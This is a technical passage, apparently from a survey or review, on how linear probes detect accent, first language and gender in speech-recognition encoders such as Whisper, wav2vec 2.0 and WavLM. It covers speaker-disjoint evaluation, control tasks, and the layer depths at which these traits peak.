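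A speaker-disjoint test also provides much less evidence than its number of recordings suggests. A probe will often label nearly all of one person's recordings the same way, so 26,867 recordings from 24 speakers give closer to 24 independent results. If each of the 24 voices had a one-in-six chance of getting the right label, seven or more would be right about 9% of the time, and eight or more about 4% of the time. A probe therefore has to get at least eight voices (33%) right for us to be fairly sure it beats chance. He and Beigi's 81.4% is far above that, but its standard error is about eight percentage points if each voice is counted as entirely right or entirely wrong.

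### Stopping the probe from recognising people

Herron and colleagues had the same problem with voice commands. Their ordinary linear probes did far better on speakers in the training data than on other speakers. On the Sonos collection, a probe could identify the speaker among more than 1,000 people almost perfectly, while probes for dialect and age were far from perfect. A probe trained to predict dialect can therefore lower its training error by identifying the speaker.

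They responded by splitting the probe. A projection, M_P, turns the 1,024 numbers of a representation, u, into five, and a classifier, M_C, predicts the group from those five. A second classifier, M_SID, tries to name the speaker from the same five numbers:

group scores = M_C M_P u

speaker scores = M_SID M_P u

Training has two stages. At first, all three parts train normally, except that the speaker classifier's errors have no effect on the projection. Once the scores settle, the error signal from the speaker classifier does reach the projection, but with its sign reversed, a technique called gradient reversal. The speaker classifier keeps trying to name people, while the projection changes in whatever way makes this harder. In effect, the projection tries to minimise

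group error − λ × speaker error

where λ sets how strongly speaker identity counts against it. The group probe is still linear, because multiplying by two grids of weights in a row is the same as multiplying by one.

The narrow projection restricts the group probe less than it seems to. A linear classifier for K classes never needs more than K − 1 numbers, because only the differences between class scores matter. Five numbers are therefore enough for gender, the age bands, and six first languages. Only Sonos's eight dialects and Fair-Speech's seven ethnic groups lose anything. This fits the team's finding that projections to 10 or 50 numbers gave similar results. The gradient reversal probably removes most of the speaker information, and the small projection helps by leaving less of it to remove.

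Gradient reversal can't completely remove speaker identity without also removing accent. L2-ARCTIC has 24 speakers, four for each first language, so knowing that a speaker's first language is Hindi narrows the choice to four people. If the five numbers contained only first language, the speaker classifier should still be right 25% of the time, compared with 4% by guessing. If it did no better than guessing, the numbers would no longer contain first language either.

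The method is harder to interpret on Fair-Speech, where the team had to treat each combination of recorded traits as a speaker. The reversal therefore discourages the projection from keeping information about age, gender and ethnicity, including the trait the probe is supposed to predict. This may partly explain why the probes did worse on Fair-Speech than on Sonos.

Gradient reversal doesn't guarantee success either. When the team used it to fine-tune a recogniser, a linear speaker classifier erased less information than a larger one, probably because speaker identity takes up several directions in the representation. An auditor using it still needs to test on new speakers.

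*AccentBox* (2024), which presents a system for generating accented speech, reports how much such changes helped its accent classifier. The basic classifier was about 96% accurate on speakers from its training data and 43% accurate on new ones. The improved version was about 62% accurate on familiar speakers and 56% on new ones, which reduced the gap from 53 points to 6. A bottleneck on the information reaching the classifier helped most. Someone who tested only on familiar speakers would have thought the changes had made the classifier much worse.

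### Controls

A score above chance on new speakers can still have several explanations, and each control tests one of them.

| Control | What the auditor does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled by speaker | Gives each person a random first language and uses it for all their recordings | The probe memorised voices, or a few lucky speakers produced the score |
| Raw sound | Trains the same probe on the spectrogram | The trait was just as easy to read before the encoder did anything |
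| Untrained model | Trains the probe on an encoder with random weights | The encoder's design produces the score without any learning |
| Description length | Measures how much data the probe needs to predict well | The probe did well only because it had a lot of data or weights |

The shuffled labels come from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which they designed for text. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real ones and 92.8% on the random ones. The difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high score is much weaker evidence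 that the representations encode part of speech.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it's less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. For accents, labels can be shuffled across speakers instead of words, because all of a person's recordings share one label. With a random split, a probe that scores 95% on shuffled first languages must be recognising voices. With a speaker-disjoint split, the shuffled labels give the probe nothing to learn that would help with new speakers, but repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows how high the score can get by luck. It's important to shuffle by speaker, because shuffling the 26,867 recordings separately would give scores very close to 16.7% every time and make almost any probe look significant.

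A stricter version of the shuffled-label test handles traits that overlap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, tested whether its probes were reading only a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept any link between position and label, and subtracted the score on the shuffled labels from the score on the real ones. All 50 probes still scored higher on the real labels. An auditor could shuffle accent labels only among speakers of the same gender. In the British and Irish recordings where every Irish speaker was a man, a probe that had learned to read only gender would do about as well on these shuffled labels as on the real ones.

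For the raw-sound control, the simplest input is the average and standard deviation of each of Whisper's 80 frequency bands, or 160 numbers per recording. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) compared each layer of several models with standard audio measurements on ten tasks, including telling nine accents apart. They split the data into five parts with the same mix of classes in each. This doesn't keep each speaker's clips in the same part, so if the benchmark has more than one clip per person, recognising voices could raise the scores of both the models and the audio measurements.

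The untrained model matters because random calculations preserve a lot of what is in the sound. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), probes trained to tell "l" from "r" were right 90% to 99% of the time on trained models and 62% to 71% of the time on untrained ones. Guessing would give 50%. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała and Higy, 2020) tested two kinds of speech model, and speech sounds were almost as easy to read from one of them before training as after. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses a model trained on non-speech sounds as its baseline. For accents, such a baseline would help an auditor distinguish between what a model learns from speech and what it learns about sound in general, such as the differences between rooms and microphones.

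Description length comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, who found accuracy too blunt to compare representations. Suppose Alice has the labels for all the recordings, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block in full. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is:

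length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block's labels, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. If the trait is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. On the lowest layer of a language model, Voita and Titov's probe was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels, so by accuracy the random labels looked easier to read. But the real labels needed 173,000 bits, compared with 302,000 for the random ones.

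For L2-ARCTIC, the blocks have to consist of whole speakers, or the probe will recognise voices from earlier blocks. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 26,867 × log₂ 6, or about 69,000 bits. If the first block has one speaker of each language, it uses about 17,000 of those bits, so even a perfect probe can only shorten the message to a quarter of its original length. If the probe gives a new speaker's real first language a probability of 1%, each of that person's 1,100 or so recordings takes 6.6 bits instead of 2.6. With so few speakers, one unusual voice could change the result a lot, so I'd use description length in addition to the shuffled labels.

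### Choices that change the score

A probe's performance depends on which part of the recording the auditor averages. Herron and colleagues compared the first position, the last position, the first second, the last second and the whole recording. The whole recording worked best, and a single position was much worse than a full second. For every trait except gender, the first second was much better than the last. They suggest this is because people begin a voice command with the same wake phrase, so the probe compares speakers saying the same words. If so, the first second's advantage wouldn't carry over to conversation.

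Pauses can also affect a probe's results. *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (Feng, Hsu and Lee, 2022) found that HuBERT, a self-supervised model, stores much of what it encodes about the speaker at positions where nobody is talking. Adding silence to a recording made the speaker easier to identify. The amount of silence varies with the kind of speech. Texas A&M University reports about seven seconds of speech per second of silence in L2-ARCTIC's read sentences, but only 2.3 in the stories speakers told in their own words. If one group pauses more than another, a probe might identify its accent more accurately just because of the extra silence. An auditor can check this by removing the silent stretches and probing again, though this also removes hesitation, which may be part of how a group speaks.

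Padding can have a larger effect. Bourrel and colleagues extended short recordings to 30 seconds and, as they acknowledge, included the padded positions in the average. For a 3.6-second recording, 88% of the averaged positions would be padding. When everyone reads the same passage, as in the Speech Accent Archive, slower readers have less padding, and a probe could use the amount of padding to separate native from non-native speakers. Roll and colleagues found that the length of a recording was easier to decode than anything else they tested except gender. Averaging only the positions that contain the recording removes this problem.

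Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using whichever probe performs best, however complex, because the aim is to estimate how much information the representation contains. It also criticises control tasks, since giving each word one random label creates an artificial problem that memorisation solves best. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that can't memorise much. For an audit, a linear probe makes more sense, because the recordings come from few speakers and a larger probe can memorise them more easily. Herron and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding a hidden layer. If an auditor uses one, it should be small. Cutting Hewitt and Liang's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

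What people say can also reveal their group. An encoder's representations contain information about words, so if the Indian speakers in a collection often ask for cricket scores, a probe may learn to detect "cricket". This can't happen in the Speech Accent Archive, and hardly at all in L2-ARCTIC, but it could easily happen in Fair-Speech, where people chose their own words. One check is to train a classifier on the transcripts alone. If it predicts the group about as well as the probe does, there is no reason to think the probe is using pronunciation.

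Recording conditions can reveal a speaker's group in the same way, particularly when each accent comes from a different collection. He and Beigi trained some classifiers without L2-ARCTIC, then tested them on recordings from the training collections and on L2-ARCTIC. The six-language version scored 100% on the training collections but 16.35% on L2-ARCTIC, which is no better than guessing. They suspect that it learned patterns specific to its sources, and their data from outside L2-ARCTIC were also badly unbalanced. An auditor should test a probe on at least one collection it wasn't trained on.

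How the auditor splits the data can change which layer looks best. Roll and colleagues used speaker-disjoint splits for L2-ARCTIC but random splits for collections without speaker information, and they warn that the random splits may inflate scores in the early layers. If so, accent and gender will seem to peak in earlier layers than they really do.

### What a probe's score shows

A probe that passes the controls shows that a trait can be read from the model, but Belinkov stresses that this doesn't mean the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models. A recogniser might likewise preserve a speaker's gender just because nothing in training removed it.

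The probe may rely on features that only correlate with the trait. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the trait's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Ordinary training of a linear probe tends towards such a classifier when the classes are perfectly separable.

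Suppose one number in a representation is +1 for every Hindi speaker and −1 for every Spanish speaker. A probe that used only this number would classify everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. Suppose also that the Hindi speakers in the training data happen to talk faster, and a second number, which measures speed, is +0.5 for them and −0.5 for the Spanish speakers. A probe that gives the second number half as much weight as the first has a margin of (1 + 0.25) / √1.25, or 1.12. Training for a large margin will favor this second probe, although speed adds nothing to the accuracy. The resulting weights mix first language with speed, and neither the score nor the weights show how much each contributes.

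A low score is also inconclusive, because the trait may be present in a form that a linear probe can't use, or there may be too few speakers to learn it from. Roll and colleagues similarly argue that if accent first becomes readable halfway through an encoder, the earlier layers may have contained it in a less accessible form.

An auditor with a good result on L2-ARCTIC could report only that, at a given layer, a linear classifier can tell six first languages apart better than chance in new speakers reading the corpus's sentences.

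## How accent, first language and gender get into a model, and at which layers

Developers rarely give a speech recogniser labels for a speaker's accent, first language or gender. A probe can often predict these traits from the model's activations anyway, because they affect the sound that enters the encoder and training doesn't remove all of their effects.

### Cues in the voice

Gender is usually the easiest trait to detect, because nearly every vowel contains two cues to it. The first is pitch. Men's vocal folds typically vibrate about 120 times a second in speech and women's about 200. The second is the set of frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, called formants. Their positions distinguish one vowel from another, but they also depend on the size of the speaker's throat and mouth, so a man and a woman who say "ee" in the same accent produce a similar pattern at different frequencies.

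Accent cues are more scattered. In *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?*, Yang, Shekar and colleagues (2023) divide them into cues within single sounds and cues in stress, intonation and rhythm. A speaker may replace an English sound with a similar one from their first language, as when a Hindi speaker says "vest" with a sound between "v" and "w". They may also time a sound differently. Spanish speakers, for example, often leave out the puff of air that English speakers release after the "p" in "pin". Some speakers stress a different syllable or pause in different places.

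A short recording may contain few of these sounds, so a model has to combine evidence from several places to identify an accent. This may be why gender information peaked at an earlier layer than accent information in 23 of the 24 encoders that Roll and colleagues tested.

### Why training preserves the cues

In self-supervised training, a model learns to predict hidden parts of a recording, and information about how the person speaks helps it do so. Suppose a Hindi speaker says "very" near the start of a recording, and the training procedure hides the "v" of "vest" a second later. The model can predict the hidden "v" better if its representations include how the speaker pronounced the first one.

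The training method affects which cues are useful. In wav2vec 2.0, the wrong options come from the same recording as the right one, so they share the speaker's pitch, and pitch alone rules out few of them. WavLM, a self-supervised model from Microsoft, instead learns to reconstruct information about the hidden sound. Its training also mixes other audio into the recordings, so the model has to separate one source from another. Herron and colleagues expected both features to make WavLM's representations richer in speaker information. Of the pre-trained models they probed, the large version of WavLM encoded the most about speaker groups, which fits their expectation, and the smaller version encoded less for most traits. A version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53 languages encoded about as much as the English one. Because WavLM differs from wav2vec 2.0 in several ways, the comparison can't show which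 difference matters.

A model trained on transcripts may preserve accent for a different reason. Accent can help it identify which word an ambiguous sound belongs to. Pitch helps less, since "vest" is the same word in a high or a low voice.

### Accent in an older recogniser

*How Accents Confound* (Prasad and Jyothi, 2020) was the first detailed study of accent inside a recogniser that converts sound directly to text. It examined Deep Speech 2, a 2016 design with two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers, which work through the recording in order and combine each position with a running summary of the others. The model was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks read in American accents.

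The pair tested it on seven accents from Common Voice, with 2,500 training clips and 1,000 test clips for each. They mostly chose sentences read by people with several of the accents, so that the words would contain little information about the speaker's accent. The error rate was 18.7% for Canadian, 20.4% for American, 36.7% for Scottish and 49.1% for Indian speakers.

They then trained an accent classifier on the output of each layer. It was most accurate on the first recurrent layer, at about 33%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell at each later layer and was lowest at the last. A second method, which clustered the representations and measured how much the clusters revealed about accent, also found more accent information in the first recurrent layer than anywhere else except the raw spectrogram.

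By that second measure, accent information dropped in the convolutional layers and then rose again. A layer can't contain more information about a recording than its input did, so the recurrent layer probably made accent easier to detect at each position by bringing in cues from elsewhere in the recording. They also calculated how much of each representation came from the speech sound at its own position, and this share fell most at the first recurrent layer, which supports that explanation. The drop was almost the same for all seven accents, so it seems to be a property of the network more than of the speech.

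Unlike accents, speech sounds such as "t" or "ee" generally became easier for a classifier to identify from the first layer to the last. The classifier was much more accurate for American and Canadian speakers than for Indian ones. Deep Speech 2 thus seems to convert sound gradually into something closer to letters, losing accent information along the way, but it seems to do this less well for the accents on which it makes the most errors.

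Accent also affected words the recogniser got right. Prasad and Jyothi calculated which parts of a recording most influenced each recognised word and compared them with where the word was actually spoken. The average mismatch was 42.6 for American speakers and 50.3 for Indian speakers.

The 33% accuracy is modest, and a linear probe might have scored lower because the accent classifier had several layers of its own. Deep Speech 2 is also a poor guide to current recognisers because it was trained only on American speech. An encoder trained to transcribe many accents may need to process them differently.

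### What fine-tuning discards

Changing the training data and task while keeping the encoder's design fixed allows a cleaner comparison. Herron and colleagues probed wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM after self-supervised training alone, after fine-tuning to transcribe speech, and after fine-tuning to identify speakers. They fine-tuned the models on English recordings from Common Voice and tested the speaker-resistant probe described earlier on voice commands from the Sonos and Fair-Speech collections.

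In most of the models, little except gender could be detected in the early layers. The other traits became easier to detect until about layer 10 of the 24 encoder layers, and later changes depended on the trait and the fine-tuning.

| Trait | Self-supervised training only | Fine-tuned to transcribe | Fine-tuned to identify speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | Fairly steady in later layers | Much less readable in later layers | Stay readable, often more so than before |
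| Dialect, ethnicity and native status | Fairly steady in later layers | Stay readable; native status sometimes rises | About the same as before fine-tuning |

Herron and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because fine-tuning tends to discard what the new task doesn't need. They suggest that differences in age and gender are "phonetic", meaning features such as pitch, and matter for recognising a person. Differences in dialect, ethnicity and native status are more often "semantic", meaning pauses, rhythm, and the choice of sounds and words. These differences would help with transcription, so the model keeps them.

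The terms are confusing because accent is largely a matter of phonetics in the ordinary sense, but the idea is plausible. The study doesn't test whether transcription gets worse when a model loses accent information.

The ethnicity results are also weak evidence about whether fine-tuning discards speaker information. Probes could detect a speaker's ethnicity from some of the models' representations only slightly better than chance, and from others not at all, so fine-tuning had little to discard. In Fair-Speech, first language and ethnicity overlap so heavily that a probe for one may partly detect the other.

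Other research supports the claim that transcription training discards speaker information. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) compares how alike two voices are in a model's representations with how alike people judge them to be. The match with human judgements got worse in deeper layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned for transcription, but stayed stable across layers in a WavLM model trained to represent speakers.

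Whisper is an exception. Its encoder learned only from transcripts, which should have led it to discard gender, but *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.6% accuracy in predicting gender from layer 25 of Whisper large-v3's 32 encoder layers. One possible reason is Whisper's large decoder, which can do some of the work of separating the words from the voice. The fine-tuned models in Herron and colleagues' study had only a small output section to turn the encoder's output into letters, so the encoder had to do nearly all of that work.

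The evidence that accent survives transcription training is also mixed. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe L2-ARCTIC and a matching set of American recordings, then plotted the representations of individual speech sounds in two dimensions. Each sound formed a single cluster across accents, so accent seemed to have disappeared. They note that this is expected, since fine-tuning trains the model to give the same output for every pronunciation of a sound.

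These findings can both be true. Yang and colleagues looked at one sound at a time, while Herron and colleagues averaged over whole recordings, which also contain pauses and rhythm. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a difference that a linear probe would find among hundreds of dimensions. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports an example from Whisper large-v2. The overall geometry of the model's representations was nearly identical for seven speaking styles, with similarity scores of 0.92 to 1.00 at every layer, but a linear probe could tell the styles apart, with accuracy rising from about 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a plot that a model lacks accent information.

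Training a model to recognise accents has a different effect. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to identify the six first languages in L2-ARCTIC plus American English. The model at first relied on recognising the speakers and did badly on new ones. They fixed this by randomly changing the pitch and resonances of most training clips by a factor of up to 1.4, which altered the voices but mostly not the accents. Accuracy on seven new speakers was then 75.9%. The model's representations of individual sounds differed most between accents at layer 9 of 12, while fine-tuning mainly changed the last four layers.

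A simpler classifier that used a weighted mix of all the layers, without changing the encoder, still reached 63.7% on the same seven people. Neither figure is precise, because there was only one test speaker per accent. But guessing would give 14.3%, so self-supervised training had probably already made accent readable from the encoder's layers.

### Separate directions for speakers and sounds

A representation has hundreds of dimensions, so it can encode both a speaker's voice and the sound they are making. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether these two kinds of information lie along different directions. They reasoned that a good predictive model should separate them, because who is speaking and what sound comes next vary independently.

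Researchers studied models that learn to predict upcoming sound from earlier sound, using audiobook recordings of 40 people. They averaged each model's representations of everything a speaker said, and did the same for each of 39 speech sounds across everyone who made it. They then applied principal component analysis to each set of averages to find the directions along which speakers varied most and those along which speech sounds varied most.

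In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of only 0.13 with their closest sound directions, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The highest similarity was 0.26.

That isn't strong evidence by itself. The representations have 512 dimensions, and random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. If all the directions were random, the closest of 39 would have a similarity of about 0.11 on average. Removing the speaker directions is a better test. For a representation z and a direction v of length 1, the calculation is:

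z′ = z − (zᵀv) v

The product zᵀv measures how far z extends along v, and the formula subtracts that amount. Removing all 40 speaker directions this way raised a linear probe's error rate from 0.45% to 82.3% for identifying speakers, but only from 25.2% to 25.4% for identifying speech sounds. Directions calculated from 251 other people also worked, but less well, raising the speaker error rate to 65.5%.

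The low initial error rate is surprising because the model was trained to pick the real continuation from several, all spoken by the same person, so knowing who was speaking couldn't help it choose. Liu and colleagues leave open why it encoded the speaker so well. Usefulness for prediction may therefore be only part of the reason such traits are readable.

The result doesn't transfer directly to accent, which affects both the voice and the speech sounds. A group's average is the average of its speakers' averages, so the difference between two accent groups' averages is a combination of differences between their speakers' averages. Removing every speaker direction would therefore also remove the difference between the groups' averages. Herron and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM with an extra speaker-identification task and found that, at layer 10, the main directions for all the group traits correlated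 strongly with the main speaker direction.

### Conformers and Transformers

Roll and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the layers at which these traits become readable, covering 24 published encoders (17 Transformers and seven Conformers) with 39 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict gender, first language, speech sound, recording length and acoustic measurements such as pitch. The recordings came from seven collections totalling more than 50,000 clips.

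Roll and colleagues found that first language, which they call accent, peaked at an average depth of 0.35 in Conformers and 0.57 in Transformers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Gender peaked at 0.16 in Conformers and 0.28 in Transformers, and speech sounds peaked at 0.21 in Conformers and 0.49 in Transformers. They conclude that Conformers "categorize early" and Transformers "integrate late". They suggest that the Conformer's convolutions cause the difference, and they predict smaller error gaps for Transformers.

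However, 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper. They share a developer, a design and much of their training data, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. Roll and colleagues report peak depths for each model, so the Whisper models can be separated from the rest.

| Encoders | Number | Accent | Gender | Speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformers | 7 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
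| All Transformers | 17 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Whisper models | 12 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Other Transformers | 5 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the reported difference between Transformers and Conformers in accent and gender comes from the 12 Whisper models. Without them, the two groups have almost the same averages for both traits. Counting them as a single model gives Transformer averages of 0.40 for accent and 0.18 for gender, which are also close to the Conformer averages.

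Gender probes on two of the encoders, Phi-4-multimodal and Granite, are only about 56% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, so the layer at which they peak means little. Leaving out both encoders does not change the conclusion. Accent then peaks at a relative depth of 0.36 in the other Transformers and 0.34 in Conformers, and gender peaks at 0.12 and 0.13, respectively.

Perhaps the fairest comparison is between wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer, and a Conformer version of it, because both began with self-supervised training. Accent peaked at a relative depth of 0.28 in the Transformer and 0.32 in the Conformer, and gender peaked at 0.09 and 0.19. Both peaks came slightly later in the Conformer, the opposite of the proposed pattern. However, the Transformer was also fine-tuned on transcripts, so the pair isn't perfectly matched.

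Roll and colleagues compare Whisper with the five other Transformers in an appendix, which reports the same averages as in the table and a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). They interpret this to mean that architecture sets the basic pattern and the training objective modifies it. They also state that the non-Whisper Transformers still process information late relative to Conformers, but the appendix they cite for this doesn't compare the two groups. It repeats the interpretation and lists some unusual models. For accent and gender, their own figures contradict the claim that these Transformers process information later than Conformers.

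Their other checks don't show whether the difference between Conformers and Transformers comes from the design or from Whisper. They removed Granite, an unusual Conformer, which made the difference for gender larger, but they kept Whisper. They also ran a regression that controlled for model size but had no term for Whisper, and the difference was then significant only for accent (p = 0.041). Finally, they trained a classifier to tell the two designs apart from the peak depths. It was right for 19 of the 24 models, but always answering "Transformer" would be right for 17, and the classifier could do well just by learning Whisper's peak depths.

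Speech sounds gave a slightly different result, with the other Transformers still peaking later than the Conformers on average (0.31 against 0.21). But these five models range from 0.00 in HuBERT large to 0.90 in Phi-4-multimodal, so the average is not very informative. The probes also worked poorly, with a best accuracy between 6% and 17% for every encoder when choosing among 39 sounds. A linear probe in Liu and colleagues' study could identify speech sounds correctly about 75% of the time from a single position. When accuracy is this low, the layer where a probe does best may be an accident of how the team aligned labels with the audio. Speech sounds are therefore weak evidence that Conformers categorise early, even though they gave the largest difference between the designs.

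Roll and colleagues also report that gender peaks before acoustic features in Conformers, but their acoustic average includes measurements that are hard to interpret, such as a recording's lowest and highest pitch. Pitch is one of the main cues to gender, and average pitch, which is more relevant than those extremes, peaked at a depth of about 0.07, before gender at 0.16.

### Why Whisper is different

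It isn't clear why accent and gender are most readable in Whisper's later layers. Training on many languages is unlikely to be the cause. Roll and colleagues compared multilingual and English-only versions of Whisper at four sizes, and the average peak depth for accent differed by only 0.002 between the two versions.

They then suggest that Whisper's combination of tasks (transcription, translation and language identification) may matter. But OpenAI trained the English-only versions just to transcribe English, and accent information peaks equally late in them. The amount and variety of training data is a more plausible explanation. Whisper learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio with many accents, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models in the study were fine-tuned on audiobooks. The decoder may matter too, for the reason given above. Padding could also contribute, since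 Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds, which could shift the results of any probe that includes the padded positions.

None of these explanations depends on the difference between Transformers and Conformers. Earlier work by Chung and colleagues, described in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), found that the training objective had more effect than the architecture on how similar two speech models' representations were. Settling the question would require training a Transformer and a Conformer on the same data with the same objective. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational and that adding convolutions to Transformers would be a stronger test.

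### Probes for single features of an accent

A probe that labels a recording "Hindi" doesn't show which features of the speech it used. Some researchers have therefore probed for particular pronunciations instead.

*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines a feature of African American English in which speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Other varieties of English have this feature too, but with different rules for when it happens. Mojarad and Tang took 6,760 examples from CORAAL, about half with the final consonant and half without, and probed Whisper small and wav2vec 2.0 base, each with 12 layers. No speaker was in both the training and test data.

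In the first experiment, a small classifier predicted whether the speaker had dropped the consonant. Its accuracy was usually 70% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In wav2vec 2.0, accuracy peaked at layer 5, rose again around layer 9, and then fell. In Whisper, it rose and then levelled off. Part of the remaining error may come from the labels, because software rather than a linguist identified the missing consonants.

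The second experiment used words ending in "nt" and "nd". Mojarad and Tang trained a classifier on the "n" from words where the speaker had dropped the final "t" or "d", to predict which consonant was missing. They then tested it on words where the speaker had pronounced the final consonant. It was right about 93% to 96% of the time and was most accurate around layer 9 in both models. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy was 46% to 53%.

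Mojarad and Tang conclude that the encoders treat a dropped consonant as a systematic variant of the full form, not as a missing sound. This would help African American speakers, because the encoder would still contain the information needed to write "went" instead of "when". But the classifier may have been recognising words. An encoder's representation of the "n" in "and" also contains information about the surrounding sounds, so the classifier could identify the word and infer the "d" from it. The team limited each word to 100 examples, which reduces the problem, but a stricter test would use different words for training and testing. Identifying the word would still be useful for transcription, but it wouldn't show that the encoder had detected a trace of the missing consonant.

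Venkateswaran, Tang and Wayland (2025), in *Probing for Phonology in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, examined three consonants that Hindi speakers often pronounce differently from Americans: a softer "v", an "r" made by tapping the tongue, and a "t" made with the tongue curled back. They used recordings of 349 native Hindi speakers talking about themselves over the phone for 20 seconds. Three Americans had rated the strength of each speaker's accent. The team trained linear classifiers to predict the rating from the representation of a single consonant.

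The middle layers were best in both WavLM, a Transformer, and Wav2Vec2-BERT, a self-supervised Conformer, so there is no sign here that Conformers process accent earlier. The classifiers' F1 scores, weighted by class size, were 65 to 74 out of 100, compared with 41 to 49 for standard acoustic measurements of the same consonants. Each speaker contributed many consonants with the same rating, so these scores would be too high if the training and test data shared speakers.

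A strong accent rating was more likely the further the model's representation of a tapped "r" or curled "t" was from typical American pronunciations, and the closer it was to Indian ones. The results for "v" were less consistent.

The team also checked which phonetic properties the classifiers relied on. For "v" and "r", the classifiers used most of the properties that distinguish the Indian pronunciation from the American one. For "t", they gave little weight to tongue position, which is the main difference. Venkateswaran and colleagues think this is because American listeners are poor at detecting that difference, so it had little effect on their ratings. If the raters had been Hindi speakers, the same method might have identified different properties as important. When an auditor uses accent ratings as labels, the results therefore depend partly on which differences the raters can hear.

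### Which layers to test

Several studies report the layer at which accent or region was easiest to detect in the same or similar models. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most useful comparisons because it used German speech. The researchers tried to identify which of nine regions each of 500 speakers came from.

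| Model | Study | Groups | Peak depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Roll and colleagues | Six first languages | 0.71 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Glazer and colleagues | Four English accents | 0.69 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Perez-Toro and colleagues | Nine German regions | 0.72 |
| Whisper medium | Bourrel and colleagues | Five accent groups | 0.71 |
| HuBERT large | Roll and colleagues | Six first languages | 0.28 |
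| HuBERT large | Perez-Toro and colleagues | Nine German regions | 0.54 |
| WavLM large | Roll and colleagues | Six first languages | 0.62 |
| WavLM large | Perez-Toro and colleagues | Nine German regions | 1.00 |

The results for Whisper agree closely across two languages and very different groups of speakers. If an auditor can test only part of a large Whisper encoder, layers 19 to 24 of 32 are a sensible choice. The Glazer figure is less trustworthy than the others because the paper's text reports 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, while its table of results by layer gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Accuracy is unlikely to rise 18 points and then fall 14.5 within five layers.

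No single layer is reliably the best source of accent information in self-supervised models. Roll and colleagues used a version of HuBERT fine-tuned on transcripts, which may be why their peak is earlier than the German one. The best layer also depends on how accent information is measured. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) converts the output of HuBERT's layers into a limited set of codes and generates speech from them. The generated speech preserved the accent best when the codes came from layers 6 and 9, but accents were easiest to distinguish from the codes themselves at layer 12.

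Knowing only that an encoder is a Conformer or a Transformer doesn't help much in choosing a layer to probe, so an auditor should probe every layer. This adds little work once the recordings have gone through the model. It also makes sense to probe the exact version that people will use, since fine-tuning can change the later layers a lot.

The last encoder layer is always worth testing because the decoder receives its output. If a trait is readable in the middle of the encoder but not at the end, the decoder probably can't make much direct use of it. In Glazer and colleagues' table, accent accuracy was 78.5% at the last layer listed, four points below the highest value, so most of the accent information seems to reach Whisper's decoder.

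The depth at which accuracy peaks is less useful for gender, because gender can be read from many layers. Roll and colleagues found a peak at a relative depth of 0.41 in Whisper large-v3, while Glazer and colleagues found one at 0.78, both with accuracies of about 95%.

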